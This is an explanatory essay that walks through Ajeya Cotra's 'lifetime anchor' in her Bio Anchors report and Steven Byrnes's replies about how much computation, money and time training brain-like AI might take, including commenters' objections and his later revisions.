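# Steven Byrnes on the "lifetime anchor" and the computing cost of brain-like AI

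## Cotra's lifetime anchor and why she gave it 5% weight

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a long draft report forecasting when AI might transform the world economy. She gave 5% weight to the "lifetime anchor", the idea that training such an AI might take about as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, replied in 2021 that her reasons for discounting the anchor fail if human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered.

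In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tries to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In a May 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, she said TAI would make economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. Her working picture of TAI is a single trained model that would have this effect once many copies of it were in use.

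### The method of Bio Anchors

The report, usually called Bio Anchors, splits the forecast into two questions. How much computation would it take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, if researchers had two to five years to work out the design? And when could someone afford that much computation?

The unit of computation throughout is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Because the quantities are enormous and very uncertain, Cotra works in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, and writes 1e24 for a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

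Cotra estimated affordability by projecting the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and companies' willingness to spend. Some of the growth rates she used later turned out to be wrong. The model's median date is 2052, according to a 2022 summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI, and Cotra rounded it to 2050.

The training requirement was harder to estimate because nobody had trained a transformative model. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and there are several ways to count what it took to make one. The lifetime anchor is the computation a single brain does between birth and adulthood. The evolution anchor is all the computation that animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Three "neural network" hypotheses assume a model that runs on about ten times the brain's computation and has about 3e14 parameters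 (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), then extrapolate from existing models how much data it would need. They differ in the "horizon length", which is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This might be a second for guessing the next word of a text, or years for the kind of trait that natural selection tests. The genome anchor assumes the same running computation but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8.

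| Hypothesis | Median training requirement with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e27 FLOP, raised to 1e28 by truncation | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. These figures come from the report itself; the Epoch AI summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and gives their medians as 1e32 and 1e37. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the report, Cotra described her numbers as "very much in flux".

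Cotra told Filan that she had tried giving every hypothesis the same weight. This hardly changed the chance of TAI within 30 years, but it changed the chance within five or ten years considerably. That makes sense because the lifetime anchor is the only hypothesis whose median compute requirement a very rich company might have considered paying for in the 2020s. The 5% weight therefore mainly affects her forecast for the early years, with little effect on her median date.

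### From 1e24 to 1e28 FLOP

The figure for the brain comes from Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asked how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, given the right software, and judged that 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods of estimation, according to his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

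Cotra gave Filan the simplest version of the argument. A brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. There are about a thousand synapses per neuron, so the processes inside a neuron would have to use a thousand times more computation than a synaptic firing before they dominated the total. The usual objection is that the brain is mysterious and must do computation that no one has counted. Carlsmith looked into many candidates for this extra computation and found most of them implausible, though Cotra still put a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty on the estimate.

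She then took a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time an intelligent person needs to get from infancy to peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives the anchor:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This is not much computation. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft, used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. At the same price per FLOP, the computation in a human childhood would cost $10 million.

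Cotra did not expect a machine built with 2020 methods to learn with as little computation as a child, so she multiplied the brain's lifetime computation by a factor with a median of 1,000, which Byrnes later named the inefficiency factor. This raises the median estimate from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP. The factor is a very wide probability distribution, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a skew towards higher values. One standard deviation above the median is about 1e32 FLOP, more than the median for a short-horizon neural network, so the lifetime anchor in her forecast is much less precise than the 1e24 figure suggests.

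Taken at face value, the lifetime distribution left a substantial probability that TAI needed less computation than AlphaStar had already used. Cotra found this hard to believe, so she truncated all six distributions. She set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to about zero, left everything above 1e27 FLOP alone, and applied a discount in between that shrinks as the requirement rises. A requirement of 1e25 FLOP, for example, keeps roughly half its original probability. The truncation removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon one, and less than 5% of each of the others.

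This is why Part 4 of the report, which turns the training requirements into dates, gives the lifetime anchor a 2020 median of about 1e28 FLOP, even though 1e24 times 1,000 is 1e27. Out of 100 units of probability, Cotra removed 30, all from the 50 below the old median of 1e27. The midpoint of the remaining 70 is the old 65th percentile, which in a distribution this wide is about ten times the old median.

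### Why a factor of a thousand

Cotra said she settled on three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had four reasons for thinking the adjustment should be large.

Existing models need far more experience than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar trained on about 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to think that scaling them up would reduce their need for data.

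These three cases range from two to four orders of magnitude, so a median of three looks reasonable, but they compare amounts of data, while the factor of 1,000 applies to computation. AlphaStar trained on its 10,000 lifetimes of data with a tenth of the computation a human brain performs in one lifetime, because its network is tiny compared with a brain. Deriving the factor of 1,000 from these cases also requires assuming that a brain-sized model would use data about as inefficiently as the small ones do.

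Cotra makes something like this assumption in her point about model size. Elsewhere in the report she supposes that a transformative model would run on ten times the computation of a brain, mainly because human designs are probably still worse than evolved ones. A larger neural network needs more computation for each second of experience, and it also needs more data because it has more parameters to train. In the scaling formula she uses, the number of data points grows with the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8. A model ten times larger therefore needs about six times as much data, so the whole training run takes about 60 times as much computation, which she rounds to two orders of magnitude.

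She also compared human technology with nature more generally. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised her on the report, had briefly surveyed artifacts and their natural counterparts. He found that the artifacts tend to be one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy use and three to five orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost. Solar panels, for example, convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to make, as Cotra told Filan. She thought that running a brain resembles an artifact's energy use, while a lifetime of learning resembles its manufacture, so the larger penalty seemed the better guide. This argument rests on an analogy and a quick survey, so it shouldn't be given much weight. Byrnes thinks that it counts the same inefficiency twice.

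Lastly, evolution may have given babies an innate sense of what faces look like, how languages are built, where one object ends and another begins, and how things fall. Even if researchers could build the same expectations into a model fairly easily, they might need some trial and error, or the model might need extra training at the start to catch up. Cotra expected this to add only "somewhat more computation", and it could hardly account for a factor of 1,000 by itself.

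The case therefore depends mostly on the evidence about data. The argument from model size depends on it too, since a larger model incurs the penalty twice only if the amount of data it needs grows as Cotra's formula predicts.

### Why Cotra doubted the anchor itself

All of this was Cotra's attempt to make the best case for the hypothesis. She didn't believe it, mainly because it conflicts with what she thought a transformative model would look like.

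Suppose the model has 1e15 parameters and performs 1e16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person processes in one second. Then 1e27 FLOP is enough for 1e11 subjective seconds, or about 100 lifetimes. Under Cotra's scaling formula, the model needs about 1.7e15 data points. Even if every subjective second counted as a separate data point, the model would get less than a ten-thousandth of that.

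She saw two ways around this. One is that a much smaller model might be enough, running on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and getting useful feedback every one to ten seconds in training. By her formula, that training run would take between 1e23 and 7e25 FLOP, which is certainly low enough. But 1e12 FLOP/s is her estimate for a mouse brain. A model of that size could only transform the economy if human engineers had done far better than natural selection, and Cotra knew of no other technology that gave her reason to expect that. She was a little more open to the short feedback times, though she suspected that the most important abilities, above all learning new skills quickly, are ones that evolution had to select for over lifetimes of months or years.

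The other way is to keep the large model and have it learn from far less data than existing trends predict. This would take a big jump in sample efficiency (how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience) within the two to five years that Cotra's definition allows. She was "not aware of any plausible paths" to it. Byrnes is interested in this second possibility, since he supposes that the brain already uses such a learning algorithm.

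Cotra also objected that, if the lifetime anchor were right, there would be a good chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for $30 million to $1 billion. Many companies had that much to spend and the rewards would have been immense, yet none had done it. In the interview with Filan, she said she had trouble believing that TAI could cost $1 million without anyone having built it, but that at $30 billion she could infer nothing from its absence. People who expected TAI within about five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance. She replied that she sort of was, "but not in an absolute sense".

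This same argument justified the truncation, and Cotra used it again when she set the weights. Using it twice is legitimate, because a hypothesis that put 30% of its probability on outcomes we have reason to reject should lose credibility as well as be truncated. The size of the penalty is less clear. Cotra calls it "almost a factor of ~2", although losing 30% is a factor of about 1.4. Either way, the penalty explains only a small part of her scepticism, since removing it would raise the weight from 5% to 7%, or at most 10%. The absence of buyers is good evidence that no method known in 2020 could turn a few million dollars into TAI, but it is much weaker evidence about a method that nobody has found.

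She also thought the lifetime anchor implied too sudden a change. The value that machine learning adds to the economy would have to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions in a very short time, and world growth from about 3% to about 30%. Technologies usually arrive more gradually. Cotra accepted that progress is sometimes sudden and that markets are sometimes wrong, but she would still have expected AI to be earning far more by 2020 if TAI had been so close.

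I think her best argument is the plainest one, and it does not depend on markets at all.

Researchers had trained many models on many tasks, and Cotra told Filan that "they always take longer to learn that task than humans do". Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's parameters a little after each batch of examples, and it had not become dramatically more sample-efficient over decades of use. Some people told her that a model with the right curriculum would learn the basics quickly and then direct its own learning. She gave their judgment some weight but was not persuaded.

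Cotra also did not think that human learning showed that training a transformative model would take little computation. In her view, people can learn from little data because natural selection shaped how they learn over hundreds of millions of generations. The lifetime anchor does not count the computation evolution needed to do this. It applies only if researchers can write down what Cotra called "the baby's development algorithm" without repeating the search that produced it, and she doubted that they could do so any time soon. Byrnes supposes that one day they will.

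## Byrnes's assumptions and his case that training would be cheap

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes starts from four assumptions:

1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which looks like a learning algorithm plus an inference algorithm that puts the learning to use.
2. The learning algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks. A new network architecture would not be different enough. Byrnes has in mind something like probabilistic program inference, where a learner explains what it observes by guessing at programs that could have produced it.
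3. The algorithm is "human-legible", but nobody knows how it works yet.
4. Researchers will eventually work it out and get TAI from it. Byrnes later added that no unrelated line of research gets there first.

He doesn't "exactly believe" these assumptions and offers no evidence for them. He compares them to the outlook of Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur and neuroscientist who thinks the cortex runs one general algorithm. Byrnes finds it plausible (a probability above roughly 25%) that, once someone understands the algorithm, industrial-scale training of TAI would be less than ten years away and training would cost under $10 million. If he is right, there would be a huge hardware overhang, meaning that plenty of chips for TAI would exist before anyone knew what to run on them.

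A commenter on the post replied that the assumptions "seem easily like the load-bearing part of the argument". The commenter agreed that the conclusions followed from them, and could imagine biology supporting the idea of a distinct learning algorithm, but saw no way to justify the claims that people could understand it and would find it. They would also have to find it before another approach reached TAI. Byrnes answered that he was arguing only "IF assumptions THEN conclusion", and that the time one path takes is an upper bound on the time until the first success. That is true, but his assumptions don't include a date for the discovery, so the bound has no date either. He estimates the delay and the price from the discovery onward, and the discovery could be soon or many decades away.

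When another commenter asked what "human-legible" meant, Byrnes contrasted it with a "nightmarishly-complicated Rube-Goldberg-machine learning algorithm", which people could find only by an automated search through a huge number of candidates. Such a search might still produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. But the algorithm it found might be nothing like the brain's, and its computing needs would be much harder to guess.

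This assumption matters most in his disagreement with Cotra, who doubted that anyone could write such an algorithm without repeating evolution's search for it. If she is right, the evolution anchor becomes relevant again.

### Cotra's two main doubts

Given his assumptions, Byrnes can answer both of Cotra's main doubts about the anchor. Her doubt about data relies on a scaling formula derived from deep neural networks, and he sees no reason why a fundamentally different algorithm would follow it. Her other doubt is that if TAI were so cheap to train, a rich company would already have trained it. He replies that people "can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist". This also removes her reason for truncating the distribution at the low end.

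Both replies work, but they don't quite contradict Cotra. Her 5% applies only to 2020 algorithms plus a few years of design work, so a discovery in 2035 would not make her hypothesis true. Her model would count it as algorithmic progress, and she accepted that such progress might eventually bring the requirement below 1e23 FLOP. The disagreement is about whether a gradual trend can represent a discovery that lowers the requirement by many orders of magnitude at once. Byrnes partly concedes this, saying that she had more or less explicitly rejected his assumptions, and he wonders whether "disagree" is the right word.

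### Does the factor of a thousand count something twice?

Byrnes directly answers two of Cotra's four reasons for multiplying the brain's lifetime computation by about 1,000. On data, he says an algorithm like the brain's should need about as little experience as the brain does. If so, her argument from model size also fails, because it uses the same scaling formula. He doesn't discuss the priors that evolution may have given babies.

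Byrnes's longer answer concerns Cotra's comparison between human artifacts and nature, which gave a larger penalty for a lifetime of learning than for running a brain. He argues that if a machine learns as much from each second of experience as a brain does, training it just means running it for 30 subjective years. The two penalties must then be equal, so Cotra's figures are different estimates of the same number.

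Byrnes thinks that both estimates are too high, because Carlsmith had already translated neurons and synapses into FLOP, and Cotra had priced those FLOP using existing computers. Any inefficiency in human hardware is in the figures already. He illustrates this with energy:

1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 5e9 FLOP per joule = 2e5 watts, or 200 kW

A brain uses about 20 W, so the machine, at 200 kW, is 10,000 times less efficient. The 200 kW estimate already describes a human artifact, so it would be a mistake to raise it to 200 MW on the grounds that human artifacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than natural ones.

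Byrnes's figure of 5e9 FLOP per joule, which he had taken from a list of supercomputers, turned out to be far too low. A commenter pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, can do more than 1e15 simple operations a second on 250 W, or about 1,000 times as many per joule. Byrnes agreed that the GPU was the closer comparison. At that efficiency, the machine would need about 200 W, only ten times as much as a brain, if the chip ran at its peak speed.

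The double-counting argument still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. But the example is less striking, since multiplying 200 W by 1,000 gives 200 kW, the power Byrnes had first thought a brain-sized computer would use.

A bigger problem with the argument is that Cotra's adjustment is mostly a penalty for bad software, which translating synapses into FLOP doesn't account for. She says she is adjusting for "how sophisticated our architectures and algorithms seem to be as of 2020". Carlsmith says his estimate holds only "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". Byrnes removes the software penalty by assuming that researchers have found the brain's own algorithm. Anyone who rejects that assumption can accept his point about energy and still keep much of the factor of 1,000.

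### Why the factor might be below one

Byrnes guesses that the factor is far below 1, at least after people have spent a few years making the code efficient. Programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for silicon chips, or they could use the chips to simulate neurons running the algorithm. He says that the simulation has a factor of 1 by definition, and that the directly written version must need far less computation. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying the same numbers.

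His biological example is the central pattern generator, a circuit of neurons that produces a rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons that send a wave of activity round a loop forever. A simulation has to track every neuron and connection, while a programmer who knew what the circuit did could write one line, y = sin(ωt + φ). Brains can't take this shortcut because neurons are about ten million times slower than chips, and a fast processor can imitate a slow parallel one but not the other way round.

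In December 2025, Byrnes added a third example to a later post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The Super Nintendo games console ran at about 3 MHz. One programmer struggled to emulate it perfectly in real time on a 3 GHz PC, although rougher emulators had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. Giving up perfect accuracy reduced the clock speed needed by a factor of about 100. But even the rougher emulators needed about eight times the console's clock speed, so the example is better evidence that simulating unnecessary detail takes a lot of computing than that the factor is below 1.

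Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s doesn't allow for a very detailed simulation of the brain, which limits how much computing could still be saved. His main method models the brain's mechanisms only in the detail needed to match the brain's performance on tasks. He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP each time a spike passes through a synapse. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter told him that deep neural networks use one FLOP for this. Real synapses are more complicated, because their response depends on recent spikes, but Pearlmutter thought that 100 FLOP was "pretty pessimistic".

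Simulations with more biological detail need far more computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates, which are 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 1e22 for a simulation of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 1e25 for one that includes their metabolism.

By these estimates, a simulation of the brain as detailed as the transistor-level calculator would have a factor well above 1,000. Carlsmith has already left out most of that detail, so the calculator example exaggerates how much computation Byrnes can still cut. The pattern generator is a better example because a line of code replaces a whole circuit. But nobody knows how much of the cortex could be replaced this way, and how much stores learned information that a machine would need too.

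Carlsmith leans towards Byrnes here. He says his methods don't identify the minimum compute needed, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. He also finds the reasons for lowering his estimates stronger than the reasons for raising them. A factor somewhat below 1 is reasonable, but there is little evidence for one far below 1.

### What training would cost

The 2019 costs below use Cotra's price for AlphaStar, about $1 million for 1e23 FLOP. In January 2023, Byrnes noted that eight A100s cost less than $10 an hour to rent. At that price, 1e24 FLOP costs roughly $2 million if each A100 runs at a third of its peak speed of about 5e14 FLOP/s.

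| Inefficiency factor | Training computation | Cost at 2019 prices | Cost at 2023 rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Cotra's median) | 1e27 FLOP | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 | 1e24 FLOP | $10 million | $2 million |
| 0.1 | 1e23 FLOP | $1 million | $200,000 |

These figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that come before it. At 2023 prices, the run stays under $10 million if the factor is no more than about 5, so Byrnes's conclusion doesn't depend on the arguments for a factor below 1. Even with Cotra's factor of 1,000, a very large company could afford the run. The factor mostly determines who could train TAI once the algorithm was public, from only a few of the richest companies to almost any university department.

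### What evolution may have supplied

Cotra's remaining reason for a large factor was that babies may be born with useful expectations about the world. If this is why they learn so quickly, a machine with only the brain's general learning algorithm would learn more slowly. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the brain probably has many specialised cost functions, or measures of success and failure, which evolution built to train different parts of the cortex. The essay also describes Byrnes's theory that one subsystem of the brain learns during life and another steers that learning. So even under his theory, researchers may need to reproduce more than the learning algorithm.

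In 2023, Byrnes accepted that human intelligence relies on some fine-tuned complexity, for example in the architecture of the brain's networks, but not necessarily more than "a small team of programmers could nail down with some trial-and-error". If a full training run costs $2 million, such a team could afford a lot of trial and error, since 100 runs would cost $200 million.

The evolved priors therefore cast more doubt on the assumption that people can understand the algorithm than on the claim that training would be cheap. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which limits how much evolution could have built into a newborn brain. But a computer program even 1% of that size would have well over 100,000 lines, and a small team would not find it quickly.

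### Human-level AI on a gaming PC

In his 2023 post, Byrnes mainly asks how much hardware it would take, three years after the method for building AGI became widely known, to run one that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He was 75% confident that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run it at human speed, and 85% confident that one on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for human-parity AGI was 3e17 FLOP/s, several thousand times more than a high-end gaming PC can do. Byrnes wondered whether those forecasters were imagining a much larger language model that could pass an easier test.

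Byrnes reached his figure by lowering Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith allowed for 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses each second. Byrnes thinks the upper end assumes too many synapses and too high a firing rate, so he lowers it to 1e14, and he counts one FLOP per spike instead of up to 100. He calls the resulting 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, because he thinks writing the algorithm directly would reduce it by another factor of something like 100, a number he says he gives "without justification". The PC's Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. If he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

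A billion seconds at 1e14 FLOP/s is 1e23 FLOP, which corresponds to an inefficiency factor of 0.1. A single RTX 4090 would take almost 40 years to do this much computation. Training in a reasonable time would therefore need many cards or a much lower factor.

Byrnes also compares the computation needed for training with the computation needed for running. By the time a person is a competent engineer at 20, their brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it does in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the ratio for AI might be "several hundred million", apparently by extrapolating from language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for this difference of about seven orders of magnitude.

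One possible explanation, which Byrnes credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that the brain is far too large for the amount of learning it does. By the scaling laws for language models, a network of its size should train for millions of years, but early humans would have died of other causes long before then. If so, people might learn from so little data because their brains are large, rather than because they use a different kind of algorithm, which would undermine Byrnes's second assumption. He thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation, partly because people's skills tend to plateau within a lifetime.

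### Cannell's objection about memory

A computer can have enough FLOP/s and still be too slow if it can't store or fetch data quickly enough. Carlsmith assumed adequate memory and warned that his estimates alone could not show which computers would match a brain. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI timelines, argued that training an AGI would take around 1,000 GPUs because of memory.

Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes (GB), even though it has 1e14 synapses. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of information that language models also contain. He guessed that GPT-3, compressed to 100 GB, contains about 100 times more of this information than a person's brain does. That implies 1 GB for a tenth of the cortex and 10 GB for all of it. An RTX 4090 graphics card can read 1,000 GB a second, so it could read all 10 GB 100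 times a second.

According to Byrnes, Cannell found it implausible that GPT-3 stores so much more information than people do, since people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people's advantage is in working out what they don't already know, and that this ability depends little on stored information.

Cannell also objected that compressed memory takes more computation to use, so Byrnes couldn't assume both a small memory and a low FLOP/s. Byrnes doubted this because, by his calculation, GPT-3 gets about ten times as much thinking from each FLOP as the cortex does. That comparison is very loose, since it treats one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. A commenter who redid the calculation found GPT-3 and the cortex roughly equal, and estimated that data traffic alone would require about 100 RTX 4090s for a model with 1e14 synapses.

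If Cannell is right, training would need more than one gaming PC but could still be cheap. At the 2023 rental price, 1,000 GPUs cost about $11 million a year. The total would be close to Byrnes's limit if training took a year, but far above it if training took as long as a human childhood.

Energy matters less. When a commenter stressed how little power the brain uses, Byrnes answered that a machine using 1,000 times as much would cost about $2 an hour in electricity. Over 30 years, that is about half a million dollars.

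In June 2024, Byrnes corrected his memory estimate. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much English text might compress to 3 GB, and Peek had also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes now felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 GB.

He also admitted to being careless about the difference between what a brain has learned and the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of an enormous number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them, but it can discard most of them after training. This would explain why training a large model and then compressing it works better than training a small one.

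Byrnes left his 75% and 85% unchanged because he had allowed for errors of this size and guesses that tracking unlikely hypotheses matters for less than 1% of the brain's synaptic activity. That may be reasonable for running a finished AGI, although 100 GB would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory. But a learner needs the spare capacity while training, so the correction makes Cannell's estimate of 1,000 GPUs for training look more plausible, even if Byrnes is right about how little hardware the trained system would need.

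## Whether a known algorithm would lead to TAI within ten years

Training TAI could be slow even if it were cheap, and someone would have to write the software first. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argues that once researchers understand the key algorithm, it could take less than ten years to develop mature, industrial-scale systems that train it to TAI. The ten years start when the algorithm is discovered, so his claim is compatible with TAI in 2035 or in 2095.

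Byrnes claims only a more than 25% probability that a known algorithm would lead to TAI within ten years, so someone who thinks the work would more likely take 15 years could agree with him.

Byrnes gets to ten years by adding two delays. His median estimate for engineering the algorithm is three to six years, and waiting for training runs to finish plausibly adds less than five.

### From an idea to industrial software

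Byrnes bases the engineering estimate on the history of deep learning. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, appeared in 2012. DeepMind patented deep Q-learning, a way of training networks by reward, in 2014. The software library TensorFlow came out in 2015. PyTorch, another software library, and Google's first TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, followed in 2016. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet, OpenAI had GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters.

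A brain-like algorithm would need some of its own software, chips and trained staff. But the GPU servers, the expertise in splitting work across chips and the willingness to spend millions on one model would carry over, so Byrnes reduces the seven years to between three and six. He warns that he is "not terribly familiar" with the history.

The seven years depend heavily on where Byrnes starts and stops counting. If the count starts when researchers understood how to train neural networks by backpropagation, in the 1980s, deep learning took more than 30 years to reach GPT-2, which wasn't transformative either. Byrnes could reply that for most of that time deep learning lacked fast chips and large datasets, which now exist. That is a good reply if he is right about how little computation the new algorithm needs. Otherwise, researchers might have to wait for hardware again.

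A commenter on the post reported a much faster case, in which the commenter and two colleagues took less than a year to turn a "janky paper" about a new machine learning algorithm into a scalable, hardware-accelerated product that solved a previously unsolved problem. The project ran on an old laptop, and the product ran on circuit boards small enough to wear on a wrist. This shows that a small team can engineer a small algorithm quickly, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long it takes to find out what goes wrong when a learner has to absorb decades of experience. People whose projects stalled are also less likely to post about them.

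Byrnes has since come to expect faster progress. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026, he expects implementing, scaling, debugging and training a fully specified algorithm to add "only a couple years". In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he gives zero to two years for the step from a seemingly irrelevant new kind of AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. This second estimate can't be compared directly with the one in his 2021 post because it starts from a later point, as he expects researchers to do much of the work on efficiency while the algorithm still looks unimportant.

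A commenter on the 2025 post objected that a simple idea can still take years to develop. The commenter wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet the models took many years of research to reach their present state. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm, the commenter argued, might need 1,000 times more computation than a human lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. Byrnes writes in the post that he can't see what bottleneck would let such an AI do impressive things and then stall its progress through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

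The commenter's objection weakens the claim that TAI would be cheap more than it weakens the ten-year claim. If early versions are inefficient, a rich company can still run them on a large cluster. The commenter expected someone to do this more than a year before it became possible to train superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

The 2021 estimate also leaves out a step that Byrnes discusses in *Two subsystems*. A learning algorithm needs something to steer it, probably including a curiosity drive and perhaps a drive to pay attention to human language. He thinks a competent researcher might get this right after a couple of tries, but it might also be very hard. If it is, the ten years would not begin as soon as the learning algorithm was known.

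### How long one training run would take

Byrnes's optimistic estimate comes from AlphaStar, which used its 1e23 FLOP in 14 days of training. A human lifetime's 1e24 FLOP would take ten times as long at the same rate:

14 days × 10 = 140 days

30 years ÷ 140 days ≈ 80

The learner would experience about 80 seconds for each second that passed, assuming an inefficiency factor of 1. With Cotra's factor of 1,000, training on the same machines would take almost 400 years, so a company would have to use far more of them.

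Byrnes points out that it also assumes the new algorithm can spread its work across chips as effectively as AlphaStar did. DeepMind had many copies of AlphaStar playing at once, so it could easily use more chips. A learner that had to go through its 30 years of experience in order would gain much less from extra chips.

A less encouraging estimate comes from measuring communication instead of arithmetic. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is the number of links in a huge random network that a computer can follow each second. It depends on how fast the machine moves data between processors and in and out of memory. For the brain, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) counts each signal crossing a synapse as one traversed edge:

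1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 2.3e13. It could have simulated a brain slightly faster than real time at the low end of the range and about 28 times slower at the high end. Training for 30 subjective years would take decades or centuries.

Byrnes replies that the benchmark sends data between random points in the network, whereas most connections in the brain are short. He divides the brain's volume of about 1 million cubic millimetres among 400 chips, roughly the number he assumes for AlphaStar. Each chip simulates a cube 13.5 mm across, and only two kinds of signal have to leave that cube.

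1. Long-range fibres have a total length of about 160,000 km. If each is 5 cm long, there are about 3e9 of them, and at 0.1 to 2 signals per second they carry 3e8 to 6e9 signals a second.
2. Short fibres cross from one cube to the next. The boundaries between the cubes have a total area of about 0.22 square metres, and Byrnes estimates that 3.5e11 fibres cross each square metre. At the same firing rates, they carry 8e9 to 1.6e11 signals a second.

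The total is 2,000 to 4,000 times lower than AI Impacts' figure for the whole brain, a gap Byrnes describes as three orders of magnitude. AI Impacts had assumed that the pattern of connections mattered little, but noted that this was worth checking.

The density of fibres is the least certain number here. Byrnes also reports a count from three small samples of brain tissue, which implied 6e12 fibres per square metre, 17 times more. He suspects that the difference is partly because the samples came from the cortex, while his figure averages over the whole brain. With the higher density, the reduction falls to about 140-fold to 240-fold, which is still large.

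A more serious problem is that even signals that stay on one chip have to be processed. An RTX 4090 graphics card reads about 1e12 bytes a second from memory. If each signal required reading one byte, 400 of these cards could handle 4e14 signals a second, which is well within AI Impacts' range for a single brain running at normal speed. Memory bandwidth would therefore still be a bottleneck even if connections were kept on one chip. Byrnes's best answer is that a directly written algorithm wouldn't need to reproduce every signal in the brain.

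Supercomputers have also improved. Byrnes noted that the TEPS record had reached 1e14 by 2021. Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave have since reached 4.1e14 on 8,192 H100 GPUs, according to 3L3C's *AI Cloud Graph Speed*.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with a person | Time for 30 subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's rate of computation | 80 times | 140 days |
| TEPS, best machine of 2014 | 0.04 to 1.3 times | 23 to 830 years |
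| TEPS, 8,192 H100s | 0.6 to 23 times | 1.3 to 47 years |
| Memory speed of 400 RTX 4090s | 0.6 to 22 times | 1.4 to 48 years |

To get 30 years of experience in five years, a learner only has to run six times faster than a person, so Byrnes doesn't need AlphaStar's speed. The last two rows both include that speed in their ranges. He also thinks TAI would need less than 30 years of experience, because the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults. If 15 years were enough, the learner would only have to run three times faster than a person. But a limit on communication could make his price too low. Even at the 2023 rental price of the older A100, 8,192 GPUs would cost about $90 million a year.

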